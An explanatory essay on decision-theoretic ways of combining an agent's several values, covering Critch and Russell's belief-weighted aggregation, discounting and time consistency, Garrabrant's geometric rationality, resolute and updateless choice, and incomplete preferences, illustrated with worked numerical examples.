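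Over many observations, small differences in accuracy add up. If Alice gave each of ten observations a 90 per cent chance and Bob gave each an 80 per cent chance, weights that started equal would end up at about 3.2 to 1 in Alice's favour. If something happens that Bob considered impossible, his weight falls to zero and stays there.

The proof starts from the point before the robot has seen anything. At that point, each Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, as with the bargains over whole policies in the previous section.

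Critch and Russell then imagine a hidden coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should maximise her utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the robot should maximise his. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum, so the same policies are best in the imaginary problem and the original one. But the imaginary problem has one set of beliefs and one utility function, so ordinary decision theory applies. The robot never sees the coin, but the cake gives it evidence of how it landed. If the cake is red, Bayes' rule raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and this probability is Alice's new share of the weight.

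If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, each of the robot's observations is as likely after heads as after tails. The robot therefore learns nothing about the coin, so its weights don't change and it maximises the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Before and after the bet

Suppose an ecologist speaks for wildlife in the road choice and a commuter speaks for people. The ecologist thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of snow before December and the commuter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, but snow makes no difference to any of the scores. An agent that gives wildlife a fixed weight of 0.45 will charge the toll whether or not it snows, giving scores of 6 and 5.

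Suppose the agent could build a successor that closes the road if it snows and opens it if it doesn't. The ecologist expects this successor to score 0.8 × 10 = 8 for wildlife, and the commuter expects it to score 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for people. Under the agent's present weights, this successor is worth 6.68, compared with 5.45 for the toll. The agent therefore has reason to replace itself, even though it judges both successors by its present weights.

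The earlier argument for keeping fixed weights fails here because the agent's later choices don't match its present judgement. The agent now counts a wildlife point that arrives only if it snows as 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and a point for people on the same condition as 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. With fixed weights, it will count those points as 0.45 and 0.55 once the snow has fallen. The successor keeps the ratio of 0.36 to 0.165, which gives wildlife about 69 per cent of the weight, enough to close the road.

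The successor has no such reason to change. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is unsure about a hidden coin, so its later choices carry out its earlier plan. After the snow, it still prefers to close the road under its new weights.

The commuter will probably feel differently. He expected to gain from the deal, but now he gets 0 instead of the 5 the toll would have given him. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. The commuter has a reason to reopen the deal if he can still block the agent's actions, whereas there is no one to object if "people" is only a column of numbers.

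*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, lists other things that the theorem leaves open. The theorem doesn't supply the starting weights, since even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal. The parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that they have already heard each other out and still disagree. If Alice learns that Bob has seen a photograph of the cake, she should change her mind about the colour instead of betting against him. She might give up some of her weight to see the photograph.

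### Agreeing for conflicting reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet only because each expects to win it. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour of the cake, and cutting the cake in half produces 40. An agent with equal weights and a single set of beliefs would therefore refuse the bet, however likely it thought a red cake was. In the road example, an agent with a weight of 0.45 on wildlife would likewise prefer the toll, which is worth 5.45, to the plan that depends on snow, which is worth between 4.4 and 4.5 at any single probability of snow.

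The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he objects that the requirement to respect unanimous preferences applies whether or not people have the same reasons for them. The objection is convincing in the cake example, because Alice and Bob can't both be right, and they wouldn't both want the bet if they agreed on how likely each colour was.

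According to Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Mongin had also shown in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a weaker condition that requires the aggregate to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events. They proved that the aggregate's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs. Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally gives a 50 per cent chance of a red cake. At that probability, the bet is worth only 15 to each of them, so the agent cuts the cake in half and has no reason to rewrite itself.

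Pivato and Tchouante point out that even this weaker condition can justify an agreement that rests on ignorance. Suppose the cake could be red, green or blue. Alice has learned that it isn't blue and thinks red and green equally likely, while Bob has learned that it isn't red and thinks green and blue equally likely. Both give green a 50 per cent chance, and averaging their beliefs gives the same answer. But if they shared what they knew, both would be certain the cake was green.

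Averaging beliefs also gives different results depending on whether it happens before or after learning. Suppose Alice and Bob have their original beliefs about a red or green cake, and the robot sees a glow through the oven door that is twice as likely if the cake is red. If the robot averages their beliefs and then updates on the glow, the chance of red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If Alice and Bob update first and the robot then averages their beliefs, it rises to 56 per cent. An agent that averages the updated beliefs again each time it learns something may therefore abandon its earlier plans.

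The robot can avoid this by averaging once and updating the result from then on. It can also use a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, an approach supported by a theorem in Dietrich (2021). In this example, the geometric average is 67 per cent whether the robot averages before or after the glow. A third option is to keep the ordinary average but give more weight to the beliefs of whichever party better predicted the glow. This uses the same calculation as Critch and Russell's rule, but it changes only the weight on each party's beliefs and leaves the weight on its utility unchanged.

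Pivato and Tchouante argue for separating the problem of finding the right beliefs from the problem of finding the right weights for people's interests, because the first is about knowledge and the second is about ethics. They see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

### Whether one agent needs several sets of beliefs

When Alice and Bob are separate people, they may decide not to share a robot at all if it refuses their bet. Critch and Russell hope that AI systems that settle such bets will make states more willing to share a powerful system instead of racing to build their own. A single agent usually can't split into separate agents, one for each of its values, so it doesn't need bets to keep its values together.

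An agent that cares about both otters and short journeys has only one body of evidence about the weather. Caring about otters isn't evidence of snow, so the agent has no reason to use a different forecast when it considers wildlife. If it uses its best estimate for both values, the disagreement disappears and fixed weights are stable again.

Separate beliefs make more sense when a value is part of a worldview, such as a moral tradition that also includes claims about which animals can suffer. The agent might think the tradition's moral and factual claims are likely to be right or wrong together. If so, a failed prediction is some evidence against the moral claims, and the agent can reasonably give them less weight. A later section discusses this kind of learning.

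Otherwise the agent would be penalising a value for the bad forecasts that happened to come with it. Critch calls the hidden coin a fiction that links "is" and "ought", because the same toss determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. Critch also suggests that someone whose behaviour roughly fit the theorem might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world. That may describe how some people change their minds, but it doesn't show that they have learned anything about ethics.

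For most agents with several goods, it seems better to combine the beliefs and keep the weights fixed. An agent can be stable with one set of beliefs and fixed weights, or with separate beliefs and weights that follow Critch and Russell's rule, but not with separate beliefs and fixed weights.

### Values with different patience

Value systems can also differ in how much they discount delayed benefits. A discount factor is the number by which a value system multiplies a benefit for each step of delay. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a patient value system with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5. It will have to choose between a benefit of 10 and a benefit of 13 that arrives one step later, and both value systems count these benefits in full on arrival. The table shows each benefit's discounted score, averaged across the two value systems, depending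 on how far away the choice is.

| When the choice comes | Take 10 at once | Wait a step for 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| In one step | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| In two steps | 5.30 | 5.55 |

If the choice is two steps away, the agent plans to wait for the 13. But when the time comes, it weights the two values equally again and takes the 10. With only the patient value, it would always prefer the 13, and with only the impatient one, it would always prefer the 10.

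The agent can remove the reversal by carrying the discounted weights forward. After two steps, the patient value's weight has fallen to 0.9² = 0.81 and the impatient value's to 0.5² = 0.25. With these weights, taking the 10 is worth 10.6 and waiting for the 13 is worth 11.1, so the agent waits as planned. If it foresees the choice, it has reason to build a successor that carries the weights forward, because it currently scores that successor at 5.55 and one that resets the weights at 5.30.

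Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, assume that the values agree about how good each benefit is when it arrives. They prove that every fixed weighted sum of this kind is biased towards the present if at least two values with positive weight have different discount factors. An agent that uses the sum is more patient about choices further in the future, because the impatient value contributes almost nothing to the sum by then. In the example, the agent discounts by a factor of 0.7 between now and the next step, and by about 0.9 between steps ten and eleven.

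If the agent were given a single discount factor between the two to avoid this, it would sometimes go against both values. In an example Jackson and Yariv use, one value has a discount factor of 0, so only the present counts, and the other has a discount factor of 1, so all times count equally. Suppose the agent can have benefits of 10, 10 and 10 over three steps, or 11, 4 and 16. The second series is better under both values, by 11 to 10 under the first and by 31 to 30 under the other. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers the first series, by 17.5 to 17.

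They prove more generally that a collective utility function can respect unanimity and be time-consistent, in their sense, only if it uses the discount factor of one of the individuals. If everyone's discount factor is different, that individual is a dictator. Jackson and Yariv conclude in *Collective Time Preferences* that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

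That seems to rule out the fix that worked in the example. Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines separate properties.

- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks future benefits in the same way at every date, counting from that date.
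- Stationarity: at any one date, delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change which the agent prefers.

Any two of these imply the third. An agent that combines different discount factors can't satisfy stationarity, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume time invariance, and that leaves only inconsistency. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when each weight is proportional to

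wᵢ × δᵢᵗ

where wᵢ is the starting weight of value i, δᵢ is its discount factor and t is the number of steps since the start. The weights of 0.81 and 0.25 follow this rule. It resembles Critch and Russell's rule, with the discount factor in place of the probability of an observation. In both cases, the changing weights are just what the agent's original weights imply once part of the future has become the past.

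Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices, so the experiment shows that they violated stationarity but not that they would have abandoned a plan.

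### Why the agent has to remember

The impossibility matters for AI systems because designers often give them a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong. Each day, an agent either plays or works. Playing is worth 0.5 to a value with a discount factor of 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 to a value with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values' discounted totals.

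| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays on the first day and intends to work from then on. The next day it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It repeats this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

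To follow the best plan, the agent has to treat the second day differently from the first, although nothing outside it has changed. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't make this plan uniquely best, because some policy that ignores the past will always do at least as well. Pitis proves that the problem is general. For the aggregate to be dynamically consistent, it must discount the future at some rate γ. If value i has weight wᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, then keeping the same weights at every step requires

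wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ

for every value that has any weight. This is possible only if all the discount factors are equal.

The solution is again to multiply each value's weight by that value's discount factor after each step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent goes to work. The agent only needs to store one extra number for each value, to track how far its weight has changed, rather than everything it has done.

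The agent's choice therefore depends on when it starts. An agent that starts with equal weights two steps before the choice between 10 and 13 will wait for the 13, but an otherwise identical agent that starts at the moment of choice will take the 10. The more patient value also comes to dominate over time. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, weights that started equal will differ by a factor of about 357 after ten steps.

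Whether this is fair depends on what the impatient value has already received. Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune on their 60th birthday. One spends hers quickly while the other saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the weights would take some of the saver's money and give it to her sister to make their amounts equal again. Most people would find this unfair, because the sister has already enjoyed her share. But Millner and Heal think resetting describes more realistically how successive generations decide how much oil to extract, because earlier generations have no say in later decisions.

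An agent that carries its weights forward binds all its later selves to the preferences it had at the start. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which lets the weights drift slowly back towards their original or newly revised values. Pitis tests it on an agent that gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With a slow drift, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's preferences on the first day, this schedule is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

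Giving the later selves a say leads to a loss of only 0.037. But an agent that can rewrite itself would still remove the drift on the first day to avoid that loss, unless it already cared about being fair to its later selves.

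## Rules that favour an even satisfaction of the values

An agent that adds up its values' scores with fixed weights ignores how evenly it satisfies them. With equal weights, it is indifferent between scores of (10, 0) and (5, 5), and it prefers (11, 0) to (5, 5) even though the second value gets nothing. People who dislike this usually want each value to get a reasonable share, or at least a reasonable chance.

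### A fair chance

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Carl, who need it equally and have waited equally long. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Carl. Many people still think the hospital should toss a coin, so that each patient gets what Diamond called a "fair shake". But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. Diamond therefore rejected the condition that the aggregate must rank lotteries by expected utility.

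Harsanyi's other main condition, unanimity, can support the toss. Suppose the hospital has $100 to give away instead of a kidney, and Ann and Carl each regard an even chance of $100 as exactly as good as $50 for certain. By unanimity, tossing a coin for the money is as good as giving them $50 each. If the hospital dislikes inequality enough to think that $100 for one person is only as good as $40 each, it must prefer the toss to giving either of them the $100. In general, a planner who respects unanimity will prefer the toss if she dislikes inequality more than the people concerned dislike risk. The scores in the road choice already allow for each value's attitude to risk, so an agent with even a slight dislike of uneven scores will sometimes prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes.

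The same problem can stop two agents from merging. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 point if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turns into its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. They would do better to merge into one AI that pursues a single goal.

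If a paperclip AI and a staple AI merge into one that adds their value functions, the merged AI will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, however small the difference. If paperclips have a 95 per cent chance of success and staples have 94 per cent, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Dai argues that each AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants. This requires a merged AI that prefers tossing a coin between the goals to pursuing either one outright. Two AIs that each maximise expected utility might therefore agree to merge only into an AI that does not maximise expected utility.

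The 50 per cent figure suits two AIs of about equal strength. An AI with only a 30 per cent chance of winning a war would have reason to accept any merger that gave it more than 30 per cent.

### Multiplying the expected scores

Scott Garrabrant, one of the authors of *Embedded Agency*, has proposed a rule that allows such preferences, which he calls geometric rationality. For each lottery L, the agent works out the expected score by each value function and then takes a weighted geometric mean of the results:

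G(L) = E(U₁)^p₁ × E(U₂)^p₂ × … × E(Uₙ)^pₙ

E(U₁) is the expected score of L by the first value function, the scores lie between 0 and 1, and the weights p₁ to pₙ add up to 1. With two equally weighted values, G is the square root of the product of the expected scores, so the agent can just compare the products. G is the weighted Nash product from the section on bargaining, with a disagreement point of zero for every value. An ordinary expected utility maximiser is the special case in which one value function has all the weight. Garrabrant offers this only as a working definition.

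The rule produces the merger that Dai's AIs need. If the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability q and staples otherwise, the product of the expected scores is 0.95q × 0.94(1 − q). The product is highest when q is 1/2, and this would be true even if the two success rates were very different. If the paperclip AI had a weight of 0.7, the merged AI would pursue paperclips with probability 0.7.

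Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. He treats the couple as one agent with two sets of preferences. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California that he cares about a lot. They think there is an 80 per cent chance the offer will come next week, and they will certainly move if it does. Garrabrant doesn't give scores, but the following ones fit his story.

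| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

If they had to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they would choose Boston. (A gamble with a one in four chance of Atlanta would do slightly better, with a product of 0.3125, but suppose they don't want to gamble on where to live.) But before they hear about the job, they have to compare whole plans.

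| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.504 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.460 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. The product of Alice's and Bob's expected scores rises when one grows by a larger factor than the other shrinks. If California isn't available, moving from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's score but cuts Bob's to a third. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the same change of fallback raises Alice's expected score by 20 per cent and lowers Bob's by only 9 per cent. Bob will probably get what he most wants anyway, so it seems fair for Alice to get the fallback she prefers.

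These preferences violate the independence axiom, which implies that adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both options can't change which is better. Garrabrant accepts the violation and rejects the axiom.

The rule's choice also depends on where each value function has its zero. If all of Alice's scores were one point higher, the product would be 1.34 for the plan with Atlanta as the fallback and 1.38 for the one with Boston, so the couple would plan on Boston. The units don't matter, but an agent has to decide what counts as getting nothing by each standard before it can use the rule.

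### A plan the couple would pay to change

Suppose the job falls through. Only Atlanta and Boston are left, with products of 0.20 and 0.30. If the couple apply their rule to these two options, they will want to abandon the plan they made a week ago and move to Boston.

A removal firm could make money from this. Suppose it has already booked them a move to Boston in case they don't get the job. Before they hear the result, they would pay a small fee to change the booking to Atlanta. If they then don't get the job, they would pay a second fee to change back to Boston, the booking they started with.

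If the coin lands in Ann's favour, a hospital that considered only its remaining options would again judge giving her the kidney outright to be worse than tossing a coin. It would therefore keep tossing without treating anyone. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate about such changes of plan has mostly concerned attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities, but that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness.

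Peter Hammond's theorem explains why the couple can't avoid the problem by choosing different scores. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that argues against the axiom, summarises the theorem as showing that any agent that meets two conditions must obey independence. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out whatever plan it judged best. The second is that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there.

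Suppose an agent prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options. If it considers only what is still possible, it will also choose Boston after missing out on California. If it is also dynamically consistent, the plan it first judged best must already have had Boston as the fallback. It must therefore have preferred an 80 per cent chance of California with Boston as the fallback to the same chance with Atlanta as the fallback, as independence requires. The same argument works for any three options and any probability.

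In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Hammond divides these conditions somewhat differently. He requires the agent's choices to lead to the same consequences in any two decision trees that make the same consequences achievable. The agent must also treat the rest of a tree as a decision problem in its own right, and have a rule that covers every finite tree. Adding a continuity condition gives expected utility. Anything the agent cares about, including regret or how it reached its decision, has to count as part of a consequence.

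Hammond later derived independence again from a condition he calls prerationality, which concerns avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. But the couple can still reject one of the original conditions and work out what follows.

### Sticking to the plan

The couple could accept that they will change their minds and plan around it, an approach known as sophisticated choice. They foresee that they would choose Boston after missing out on the job, so they regard the plan with Atlanta as unavailable and settle for a product of 0.46 instead of 0.504. The removal firm can't exploit them, because they won't pay for a change that they expect to reverse. But if they could, they would still sign a contract that forced them to move to Atlanta when the job fell through, even if each of them lost 0.03 points whatever happened. An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to rewrite itself if it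 can.

The couple could instead stick to their original plan, following the theory of resolute choice that McClennen developed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). They would move to Atlanta and refuse to pay to switch to Boston. They would keep dynamic consistency but give up the condition that only what is still possible matters.

Garrabrant's couple go further. He describes them as updateless, meaning that when they learn they can't move to California, they still consider the possible worlds in which they could. Suppose they had accepted the job without ever discussing a fallback, and the job's funding then disappeared overnight. They could ask what they would have planned if they had thought of this possibility, and they would move to Atlanta because that is what they would have planned. In general, an agent that uses updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have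 been best from an earlier standpoint, even if it never actually chose that policy.

Bob loses out, because he scores 0.2 in Atlanta and would have scored 0.6 in Boston, and California can no longer make up the difference. *On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute choice to keeping any commitment that was worth making but has become a disadvantage to keep. The comparison is fair if the couple agreed on Atlanta, since Bob accepted a risk in return for a likely benefit. It is less convincing if they never discussed it, because then Bob is bound by a deal he never made but would have agreed to.

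The earlier theorem about choosing successors does not apply to the resolute couple, because it covers leaders whose choices depend only on the lotteries on offer. It requires such leaders to appoint someone who would choose as they would in each situation. Suppose a couple who apply the geometric rule afresh each time appoint a friend to decide for them once the news arrives. Offered only Atlanta and Boston, the couple would choose Boston, so they would have to appoint a friend who would also choose Boston. But before the news they prefer a friend who would choose Atlanta, so they are unstable, as the theorem implies.

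The resolute couple would choose Atlanta themselves after missing out on the job, although they would choose Boston if California had never been possible. Their choice depends on more than the lotteries on offer, so they violate the theorem's other axiom. They can appoint a friend who thinks exactly as they do and be content with the result.

Alice and Bob could instead appoint a friend who adds their scores, with a weight of 7/12 for Alice and 5/12 for Bob. The weighted sums are 0.71 for California, 0.67 for Atlanta and 0.54 for Boston, so this friend would choose California if possible and Atlanta otherwise, without considering what might have been. As with a single Nash bargain over all decisions, weights like these exist for any plan that maximises the product, though the agent may have to settle a tie by tossing a coin and recording the result.

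A resolute geometric agent is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It can approve a successor that uses its own rule, but if it has foreseen every decision, it would equally approve one that adds up the values using fixed weights. The two successors might act differently if the plan didn't cover an option that came up. The one that kept the original rule is updateless, so it would work out what it would have planned had it known about the option, while the other would keep using its old weights.

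### Being fair without breaking the axiom

Some critics think the couple can get what they want without giving up independence, for example by making the missed job part of the outcome. Living in Atlanta after missing out on California would then be a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was never any job, and a single utility function could rank them differently. Broome suggested something similar in reply to Diamond. If a fair procedure matters, getting a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting one without a draw.

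This works formally, but the outcomes would have to record how likely the job had been, not just that the couple missed out on it. With the scores above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California was greater than 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, the products are 0.324 with Atlanta and 0.34 with Boston. The utility function would therefore have to include a separate judgement for each probability, and the couple would still need the geometric rule, or something like it, to work out those judgements.

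In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects to unlimited redescription because it could excuse any series of choices. Even the academic who paid the dean three times could say that a full professorship after three trades is a different outcome from one after no trades. Gustafsson would count two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. That restriction seems sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the couple's preference is rational, because the dispute is about whether they should care, as they do, how likely Bob was to get what he wanted.

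A second suggestion is that Alice and Bob compensate each other directly. If Bob could make up Alice's loss in Boston, or Alice could make up Bob's in Atlanta, they wouldn't need to use one city as compensation for another. If they could transfer points one for one, they should move wherever the total is highest and share the points. Atlanta totals 1.2 and Boston 1.1, so they would choose Atlanta over Boston whether or not California had been possible, and the violation of independence would disappear.

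Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise the sum if they can make such transfers freely. He chose the example of deciding where to spend the rest of their lives because it is hard to see what could fully compensate the loser. Similarly, an agent with several values can't always make up for a loss to one of them. If it opens the road, it might restore a wetland elsewhere, but no number of wetlands would make up for losing a species that lives only in this forest.

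The critics' third suggestion, covered earlier in the discussion of paperclips and staples, is to toss a coin once and then maximise whichever value function wins. This works well for Dai's AIs because each gets the same even chance that the geometric rule would give it, and the AI they build is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

A coin toss works less well for the couple. If Alice won, they would move to Atlanta even if Bob got the job. If Bob won, they would move to California or, failing that, Boston. Before the toss, Alice would expect 0.75 and Bob 0.56, for a product of 0.42. They would do better to agree to turn down the job with probability 3/8 and move to Atlanta whenever they didn't go to California. Alice would still expect 0.75, but Bob would expect 0.60. A toss between single value functions can therefore miss opportunities for compromise. An agent can avoid this by choosing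 weights first and tossing a coin only between options that tie, as in the bargain over the road with a disagreement point of (5, 0).

Another dispute is about whether a couple can have preferences. Garrabrant asked one critic why Bob should be able to have them if the couple can't. The critic answered that rules for making group decisions don't generally behave like preferences, and that Harsanyi had shown that only a weighted sum does. The critic would therefore call Garrabrant's rule by an existing name, such as Nash bargaining, and describe it as a procedure a group might adopt, not as a kind of rational preference. Garrabrant's question is still a good one for anyone who thinks a single person also contains several sets of preferences, but it doesn't show that Bob or the couple should violate independence.

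### When both values expect to lose

Gustafsson raises a more serious objection, aimed at prioritarianism, the view that gives priority to the worse off. Prioritarians apply a function that rises less and less steeply, such as the square root or the logarithm, to welfare before adding it up. An ex-post prioritarian applies the function to people's welfare in each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. An ex-ante prioritarian works out each person's expected welfare and then applies the function.

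Multiplying expected scores ranks plans in the same order as adding the logarithms of those scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Geometric rationality therefore has the same form as ex-ante prioritarianism, with value functions in place of people.

The ex-ante version respects unanimity when the agent makes a single choice, which is its main attraction. Gustafsson shows that it can violate unanimity when the agent chooses after a chance event. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent manages a northern or a southern forest. The agent will then choose between a balanced plan and an uneven one, which have the following scores for wildlife and people.

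| Coin | Forest | Balanced plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Northern | (5, 5) | (9, 2) |
| Tails | Southern | (5, 5) | (2, 9) |

If the agent waits for the toss and then applies the geometric rule to its remaining options, it will choose the balanced plan in either forest, because 25 is greater than 18. Before the toss, the expected score on each value is therefore 5, but it would be 5.5 if the agent chose the uneven plan in either forest. Applying the rule at each choice thus lowers the agent's expected score on both values. Gustafsson proves that examples like this exist for any function of the kind prioritarians use.

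A resolute agent avoids this result. Before the toss, it compares a product of 30.25 for always choosing the uneven plan with a product of 25 for always choosing the balanced one, so it chooses the uneven plan and sticks to it. Gustafsson accepts that the argument doesn't defeat this version of the view, but he has two further objections.

One problem is that the starting point is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason for the agent to judge its plans from just before the coin toss rather than from some earlier or later time. If each agent judges plans from the time of its own first choice, two agents can still do badly together. Suppose one agent will manage the northern forest if the coin lands heads, a different agent will manage the southern forest if it lands tails, and neither exists as a decision maker before the toss. Each will choose the balanced plan, and the expected satisfaction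 of each value will again be 5 instead of 5.5. Judging everything from the beginning of time would solve this, but people who might never have existed arguably had no expected welfare then.

The last problem matters less for an agent's own values, because a value such as wildlife can have a score in every possible history. An agent that builds both managers can also give them the same plan. But two agents with separate origins may judge their plans from different points. An agent's later behaviour depends on when it started, as it does when an agent freezes a scale or carries discounted weights forward.

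Gustafsson also objects that resolute agents abandon the concern that made prioritarianism attractive. Once the coin lands heads, the agent knows that the uneven plan will leave people with 2 points and wildlife with 9. It could give them 5 each, but it chooses the uneven plan because of how things looked before the toss. Someone who wanted to help whichever value is doing worse should find this hard to accept. It is less of a problem for someone who shares Diamond's concern, since each value had the same chance of coming out ahead.

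An agent that cares about evenness in actual results can follow the ex-post version instead. It can multiply the scores in each outcome, or add their logarithms, and then average over outcomes. It would choose the balanced plan in both forests. Because it ranks lotteries by the average of a single number, it is an ordinary expected utility maximiser and will approve of a successor that does the same. But it violates unanimity, because it will choose the balanced plans even if it has to commit before the toss, when the uneven ones have higher expected scores on both values. It also has no reason to toss a coin for the kidney.

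### How far fairness should reach

The couple's plan assumes that Bob's good fortune in one possible world can make up for his disappointment in another. Garrabrant doesn't think this is true of every value. He imagines someone who gives a weight of 2/3 to saving the world and 1/3 to playing video games. At first this person plans to spend all his time on saving the world, because it has more weight. That plan doesn't last, so he divides his time in proportion to the weights. He then notices that he could save more worlds and play more games if he devoted himself to saving the world only in the worlds where he had an unusually good chance of success.

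Garrabrant makes this precise with five equally likely kinds of world. An hour of work has a tiny chance of saving the world in world 1, twice that chance in world 2, three times that chance in world 3, and so on. If the geometric rule treats the desire to play as a single value that counts hours in all five worlds, the person should play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the others.

He thinks this treats the desire to play unfairly. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world, but someone who wants to play video games wants to play in the world he is in. If he is in world 5, hours of play in world 1 don't satisfy that desire. If he could choose before knowing which world he was in, then as far as games are concerned, he would accept fewer total hours in exchange for an equal share in each world.

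Garrabrant therefore splits the desire to play into five value functions, one per world, each with a weight of 1/15. The desire to save the world remains a single value function with a weight of 2/3. The table shows how much time the person should now spend on saving the world.

| World | One value for play | A separate value for play in each world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
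| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

The person still works hardest where work does the most good, but he always keeps some time for games. Garrabrant says that never playing in some possible world would be a sign that the person was exploiting his desire to play there. He adds that even this division may be too demanding, because people in other possible worlds aren't present to enforce their share of the deal.

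The same question arises for Alice and Bob. If Bob cares only about living well in the world he is in, then once he misses out on the job, he gains nothing from the world in which he got it. Suppose the couple split both sets of preferences by world in this way. When they choose a fallback, only their scores if the job falls through matter, so Boston wins by 0.30 to 0.20. They reach the same answer whether they decide before or after the news.

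If an agent splits all its values across possible worlds and weights each part by the probability of its world, it ranks plans by the expected sum of the weighted logarithms of its scores, which is the ex-post rule. The agent still favours even results, but it obeys independence and doesn't need resolve to follow its plans. It breaks independence only when it lets success for a value in one possible world make up for neglecting that value in another. That may be reasonable for a value such as saving the world, but the chance that a road would be open doesn't help a commuter who finds it closed.

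## Leaving some conflicts between values unresolved

An agent that doesn't know how to weigh wildlife against people can keep every weight it finds reasonable instead of choosing one. It then prefers one option to another only if the first does better at every weight. Suppose the agent in charge of the road accepts any wildlife weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Each option's total changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so the agent only has to check the two ends of the range.

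| Option | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the road | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Open it | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Charge a toll | 5.4 | 5.6 |

At both ends, the toll is better than opening the road, so the agent prefers the toll. Closing the road is worse than the toll at one end and better at the other, so the agent doesn't rank those two.

Being unable to rank closing against the toll is different from judging them equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to the toll would make it better than closing. But raising both of the toll's scores by 0.1 gives totals of 5.5 and 5.7, so closing still scores higher at a weight of 0.6. The improved toll is better than the original, yet the agent still can't rank it against closing. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete.

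### When every function has to agree

In general, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one. It holds a lottery p to be at least as good as a lottery q if and only if

E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every function u in the set

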